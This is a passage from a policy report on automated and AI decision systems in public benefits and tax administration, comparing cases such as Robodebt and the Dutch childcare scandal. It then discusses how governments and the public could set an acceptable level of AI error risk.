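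Another DWP model uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In 2024, after a request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, the department released its fairness test, which found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The test did not cover race, sex or religion. The department considered the model reasonable and proportionate because an official makes the final decision.

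That answer deals with only one of the possible harms. An official may reject a wrong flag and pay the advance, but the check takes time, and people who ask for an advance usually need the money immediately. Even if officials make no mistakes, a group that the model flags more often without good reason will wait longer, and its members may never learn why. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware of AI that affects them, and that gaps in British regulation will leave some without redress.

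The Canadian government plans to have the Canada Revenue Agency automatically prepare tax returns for people with low incomes and simple finances, starting with about a million people and reaching up to 5.5 million for the 2028 tax year. Many of them miss out on benefits because they do not file. The main risk is that the agency pays someone wrongly and later demands the money back. Canada's directive that assigns impact levels does not cover the agency.

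As it automates public services, Canada also plans to cut its federal workforce by about 40,000 from its recent peak, which will leave fewer officials to sort out mistakes. Policy Options' *Carney's AI push risks harm as Ottawa automates public services* (2026) argues that early failures in immigration and social assistance show how services can break down without human judgment.

### Four features compared

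| Case | Effect of a typical harmful error | Can the government reverse it? | Chance to object first | When errors surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A demand for money | The debt, but not all its effects | Yes, but the person had to supply the evidence | Before launch, inside the department |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Lost benefit and a large debt | Partly, many years later | Limited, because of the all-or-nothing rule | Public by 2017 |
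| Michigan | A fraud penalty | The penalty, but not all its effects | Ten days, often by a message nobody saw | Within two years |
| Canadian visitor visas | A slower decision | Mostly | An officer decides before any refusal | Seldom, if the error favours the applicant |
| Swedish routine decisions | A wrong payment or calculation | Usually | Depends on the decision | Uncertain, because checks were weak |
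| US Medicare trial | Delayed or refused treatment | Yes, but not the lost time | The doctor can resubmit, while the patient waits | Depends on who appeals |
| British fraud models | A delayed payment | Mostly | An official checks before any refusal | When officials record the results of checks |

The worst outcomes came when automated systems took money from people who had little. A refund years later could not undo an eviction or a bankruptcy, so whether a decision counts as reversible has to depend partly on how long the person can wait for a correction. Errors did much less damage where software could only approve a case or pass it to an official.

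A chance to object beforehand helped less than one might expect. Under both Robodebt and Michigan's system, agencies contacted people before making many of their decisions, but went ahead when people did not reply. In a later phase of Robodebt, about 48% of the people who received a first letter ended up with no debt. But the chance to object did not protect people who never saw the letter or could not find old payslips. An agency could avoid much of this harm by requiring an official to investigate whenever someone does not reply.

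Early discovery of Robodebt's errors was also not enough to stop it. Human Services had evidence of the scheme's inaccuracy in 2014, a year before it began, and the public had it by early 2017, but nobody with the power to stop the scheme did so until late 2019. A rule that automatically suspended a system when its measured errors passed a limit would have made the evidence harder for ministers and officials to ignore.

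### What a selected set cannot prove

These cases are among the best documented, but the failures are well documented because they were failures. The cases therefore cannot show how often automation goes wrong. If governments run thousands of automated systems and three become scandals, the failure rate could be very low, or many smaller failures could have gone uninvestigated.

There are too few cases to separate the effects of the four features and show which matters most. In all three of the failures, Robodebt, the Dutch scandal and the Michigan case, governments took money from people with low or uncertain incomes after coming under political pressure to find savings or fraud. The successes also differ from the failures in more than what they automated, since Sweden has unusually good population records.

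There is also no comparison with human decisions. Australia's manual checks were more accurate than income averaging in the 2014 test, but they covered far fewer cases, so some overpayments presumably went unnoticed. To determine whether automation reduced total errors, an auditor would have to examine both the old process and the new one.

An auditor could run a better test by drawing 100 systems at random from a government's public register, including routine ones, and measuring their errors, savings and later costs. If none of the 100 had caused serious harm, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the listed systems had done so.

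## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

If an auditor found that fewer than 3% of a government's AI systems had caused serious harm, whether that was too many would depend on how much harm people would accept in return for the systems' benefits. Researchers have tried to measure this since the 1960s, when the technology in dispute was often nuclear power.

### Inferring tolerance from the risks people already run

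In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using a society's accident records to work out how much risk it tolerates. He assumed that the death rates people had lived with for decades in driving, flying and mining showed how they balanced risk against benefit. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) summarizes his main results. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. People seemed to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease. Acceptable risk seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

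The first result would matter to a benefits agency, because claimants don't choose to have a system check their claims. If Starr was right, the agency should face a far stricter limit than a ski resort, where skiers choose to take the risk.

Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis with Starr's data. Starr had compared miners' accident rates with their whole wage, although miners would earn something even for safe work. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for that basic pay, the relationship between risk and benefit became linear instead of cubic. Across voluntary activities, they found that risk rose with roughly the square of the benefit. For involuntary activities it rose with the sixth power, but that curve was based on only three data points. The two curves crossed, so there was no fixed ratio of 1,000 between them. Starr had also valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, while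 another plausible method gave about $100.

Better data would not fully fix the method. Accident records measure actual risks, but people act on the risks they perceive, often with poor information, and their attitudes change. Australians lived with Robodebt for four years, but many of those who received demands for repayment had no idea how the government had calculated them, so the scheme's error rate does not show what Australians would tolerate.

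### Asking people directly

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how much risk would be acceptable. The members generally thought current risks were too high, which undermines Starr's assumption that society had already settled on levels it could accept. They would tolerate more risk from things they considered more beneficial. Their answers also depended on qualities that death rates don't measure, such as whether a risk was new or voluntary.

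A larger and more representative sample would help, but the answers would still depend on the choices people were offered. In their 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff and his colleagues argue that people accept a risk only as part of an option, whose risks, benefits and costs they weigh against those of the alternatives.

Suppose a tenant with no savings is waiting for housing support. The error rates below come from the earlier cost comparison and, like the waiting times, are invented.

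| Option | Wrong decisions | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | 4% | 8 weeks |
| AI alone | 5% | 1 day |
| AI with full review | 3% | 1 week |

If she can choose only between the first two options, she may well pick AI alone, and a pollster would record that she accepts a 5% error rate. If the third is also available, she may reject 5% as too high, even though her attitude to errors has not changed. So there is no single tolerance for a survey to discover, and whoever chooses the options has a good deal of influence over the result. An agency that asks the public to choose between full automation and the present backlog will probably find support for full automation.

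*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment whose scenarios differ in whether they mention an agency's dependence on AI. In one, an AI system processes every welfare application and cuts administrative costs. Another adds that the agency has laid off many of its officials and now has to trust the AI even when its decisions look flawed. A government that told people only about the savings would not learn what they think of depending on the AI.

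### Experts and borrowed standards

Experts can compare more options than a survey can, and they can correct for the public's mistakes about probability. *Risk within Reason*, an article on how society manages risks to life, calls for more analysis. It argues that society puts too much weight on vivid but unlikely dangers and on new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, and does too little about the risks from cars and diet.

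The calculations include value judgements. In the cost comparison, AI alone was the better choice if a wrong decision cost less than £650, and full review was better if it cost more. A statistician can measure the error rates, but her training does not equip her to put a monetary value on six weeks without rent money.

Copying an existing standard is quicker, and a standard that has worked for decades has some evidence behind it. But it also reflects the benefits and alternatives in the field it came from. Aviation's limit of one catastrophe per billion flight hours suits an industry that can meet it at a price passengers will pay. An agency could instead use its own officials' error rate, say 4%, as the maximum it will accept from a machine. That would at least keep the error rate from rising, but it has the same flaw as Starr's method, because claimants may never have known about the 4%,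 let alone agreed to it.

### What recent surveys have found

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation than one that put innovation first. The preference appeared in all three areas and in every country, although in China it was too small to be statistically significant.

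Respondents also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies, but this preference was only about a quarter as strong. It came from their answers about AI in policing and warfare, and they had no clear favourite for AI at work.

These results help a government choose the general direction of its rules, but an agency can't use them to decide how many errors to allow. A person who prefers safety to innovation might accept one wrongful suspension per 250 claimants, or might accept none.

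People's acceptance of AI varies widely between uses. In *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, participants rated how far AI should be involved in 17 tasks. The average rating was highest for searching for information (about 67) and lowest for delivering a court judgment (about 22). Nearly a quarter of participants wanted no AI at all in court judgments.

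The best figures on how much accuracy people would trade for speed come from a study of welfare decisions. In *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) surveyed 987 people in the United States and 1,462 in Britain in 2022. Participants compared public servants with a series of AI systems that were faster but wrongly rejected more claims, and rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, Americans would give up 2.4 percentage points of accuracy to get a decision one week sooner, and the British would give up 5.

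The British participants also rated an AI that was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant. Their average rating was 45.4, slightly in favor of the public servant, so most of the resistance to the other systems came from their errors, not the absence of a person. Telling participants that claimants could seek redress if wrongly rejected made no detectable difference to the trade-offs they accepted.

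Among the invented housing agency's 98,000 honest claimants, five percentage points would mean 4,900 more wrong decisions, over twelve times the number its limit of one in 250 allows. People might well have answered differently if they had seen the number of families instead of a percentage that may sound modest.

*Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* raises the same concern about its own results. Participants gave up some accuracy to make an algorithm's effects more equal between groups, but it was unclear whether they understood the percentages. A second experiment therefore gave absolute numbers, specified the direction of the errors and explained the consequences. An agency that wants to base a limit on public opinion should provide these details from the start.

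### The views of the people most exposed

Averaging everyone's answers hides a disagreement between people who claim benefits and people who don't. In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, whatever its combination of speed and accuracy. The average gap was 5.9 points on the 100-point scale in the United States and 5.7 in Britain.

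These gaps are not huge, but a national poll would largely miss them. Only about a fifth of the American sample were claimants, so with a gap of 5.9 points, the overall average is about 1.2 points below the average for non-claimants and 4.7 points above the average for claimants. An agency that set its tolerance by the overall average would mostly follow the views of people who will never use the system.

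When Dong and colleagues asked some non-claimants to answer as they thought a claimant would, the Americans overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points. The British overestimated it by 4.2, even though they earned a small bonus for accurate guesses. British claimants predicted non-claimants' views accurately. Knowing a claimant, or having once claimed a different benefit, did not noticeably improve anyone's guesses. The published version of the study, *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (2025), adds an experiment on speed and false rejections with 800 Americans and reaches the same overall conclusion.

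Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who expected AI to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety, while those with high incomes, a good education and managerial or professional jobs had a weaker one. Most of the officials who accept risk on the public's behalf belong to the second group, so they have reason to distrust their own sense of how much risk claimants would tolerate.

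### Who accepts the risk in three governments

| | Who accepts the risk | Speed | Consistency | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A trained official at the "lowest appropriate level" | Fast | Weak, because officials may apply different tolerances | One named person, who may be fairly junior |
| Britain | Senior leaders set the tolerance and project teams apply it | Slow to set, then fast | Better within a department than between departments | Leaders answer for the tolerance, teams for their scores |
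| Canada | Ministers, for the highest-impact systems | Slow | Good for the few systems that reach them | Ministers answer to Parliament |

OMB wants American agencies to delegate the decision to accept risk so that they can act swiftly. It encourages them to choose the official accountable for the results of the program that uses the AI. That person probably knows the work best, but also has the most to gain from going ahead. The official must receive the comments from the independent internal review before signing the risk acceptance, but can still sign over the reviewer's objections. OMB does not require the official to state how much harm they are accepting, so two officials could accept very different amounts and both comply.

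Only an agency's chief AI officer can waive a required safeguard. A less senior official can sometimes accept the harm that remains after the safeguard is applied, even though that decision may affect more people than a waiver would.

Britain's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* says leaders should set the risk appetite for a whole organisation, or at least a wide team, so that projects are treated consistently. It describes setting the appetite as the most challenging part of managing risk, and warns that without clear and measurable levels, teams run into obstacles that eventually stifle innovation. The warning is sound, because a team that knows the limit does not have to negotiate one for each project.

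However, the toolkit's example levels are in words, and under one of them, a department with an "eager" attitude to legal risk could take on projects with a high chance of a successful legal challenge if the benefits might be exceptional. This is alarming because a successful challenge usually means that the government broke the law. A departmental board can reasonably decide how much money to risk, but it is hard to see why it should be able to accept probable illegality on behalf of the people affected.

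In Canada, Level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. This leaves the decision to people whom Parliament can question and voters can remove. It works only because few systems need the committee's approval, since it could not examine hundreds properly. Ministers also need accurate information, and the Australian Cabinet committee that considered Robodebt was given a misleading proposal.

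### Experts, politicians and citizens' panels

Supporters of expert control can point out that most people have never seen a system's error rates and that politicians react to whichever failure is in the news. Opponents answer that nobody elected the experts, and that choosing between missing fraud and evicting families is not a technical matter. Both concerns can be met if experts estimate the harm from each option and someone else decides how much to allow. The UK's Health and Safety Executive did something like this when it based its criterion for major accidents on a decision ministers had made about Canvey Island.

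Elected politicians have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, because they also decide on the taxes and services that they must weigh against it. But the people a faulty benefits system harms tend to be few and poor, while a minister gets credit for the savings immediately and may have left the post before the errors emerge. Politicians can reduce the temptation to accept too much risk by setting a limit in law before any department has savings at stake, and by making suspension automatic when a system exceeds it. Courts would still have to protect people whose rights a majority is willing to overlook.

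A citizens' panel gives ordinary people, often chosen at random, time to question witnesses and discuss the options, so it can deal with trade-offs that a short survey cannot explain. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence, the first national public assembly on AI governance, which Zhang's research team organised.

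Critics can say that a panel is small, that its organisers choose the evidence and the options, and that voters cannot remove its members. A panel of 40 that mirrored the American sample in the welfare experiment would include about eight claimants, whom the others could outvote. Organisers can recruit more of the people most exposed to the risk, and let members call their own witnesses and add options. If the panel only advises, the politicians who act on its advice remain accountable for the result.

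Governments can also ignore the advice of citizens' panels, though panels have sometimes changed major decisions. In 2017, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended replacing the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and voters did so in a referendum the next year. Evidence of a panel changing a government's decision about AI is much harder to find.

### Deciding whether to use a system at all

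Agencies often consult the public only after buying an AI system, so people can comment just on how to use it. *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a US science policy organisation, recommends four steps for state agencies to involve the public earlier.

1. The agency asks affected communities what the problem is, and whether they would prefer a solution without AI.
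2. It publishes an assessment of the system's benefits, harms and alternatives, and invites comments.
3. It goes ahead only if the evidence shows that the public benefit "substantially outweighs" the potential harms, and explains how people's views shaped the decision.
4. It evaluates the system within two years, and stops using it if it no longer meets that test.

The memo would also ban some uses outright, including social scoring, face surveillance and predictive policing.

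The third step sets a strict standard, which could lead an agency to reject a system that would reduce harm if the agency counts the system's harms without subtracting those of the existing process. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 4,000 people a year and a new system would wrongly refuse 2,000. Those 2,000 refusals are a serious harm, but rejecting the system would mean 2,000 more of them each year. The required list of alternatives could prevent this mistake, as long as it includes keeping the existing process.

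An agency might also avoid the process by deciding that its systems are not risky enough to need it. California passed a law requiring a yearly inventory of high-risk automated systems in state government, and its technology department reported that there were none. The Federation of American Scientists cites public examples of potentially worrying systems at several state agencies.

Federal policy requires agencies to seek public feedback on high-impact AI. OMB suggests methods ranging from usability tests to public hearings, but none gives the public a vote or a veto.

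Anna Lenhart, in a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, suggests a more permanent role for people subject to AI decisions, modeled on the FDA's patient representatives. According to the federation, the FDA recruits patients, relatives, caregivers and others, vets them, and appoints them as special government employees. A benefits agency could appoint claimants in the same way. Over several years they could learn enough about the system to challenge its error rates, which a member of the public at a single hearing seldom can. They might also come to think like the officials they work with, so the agency would need to replace them regularly.

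Data & Society (2023), a research institute, reports that public participation in other fields has led to better programs and to the rejection of proposals that communities did not support. Whether the public can reject a proposal is a fair test of whether an agency means to share the decision. The public can no longer realistically do so once the agency has signed the contract and dismissed the officials who did the work by hand.
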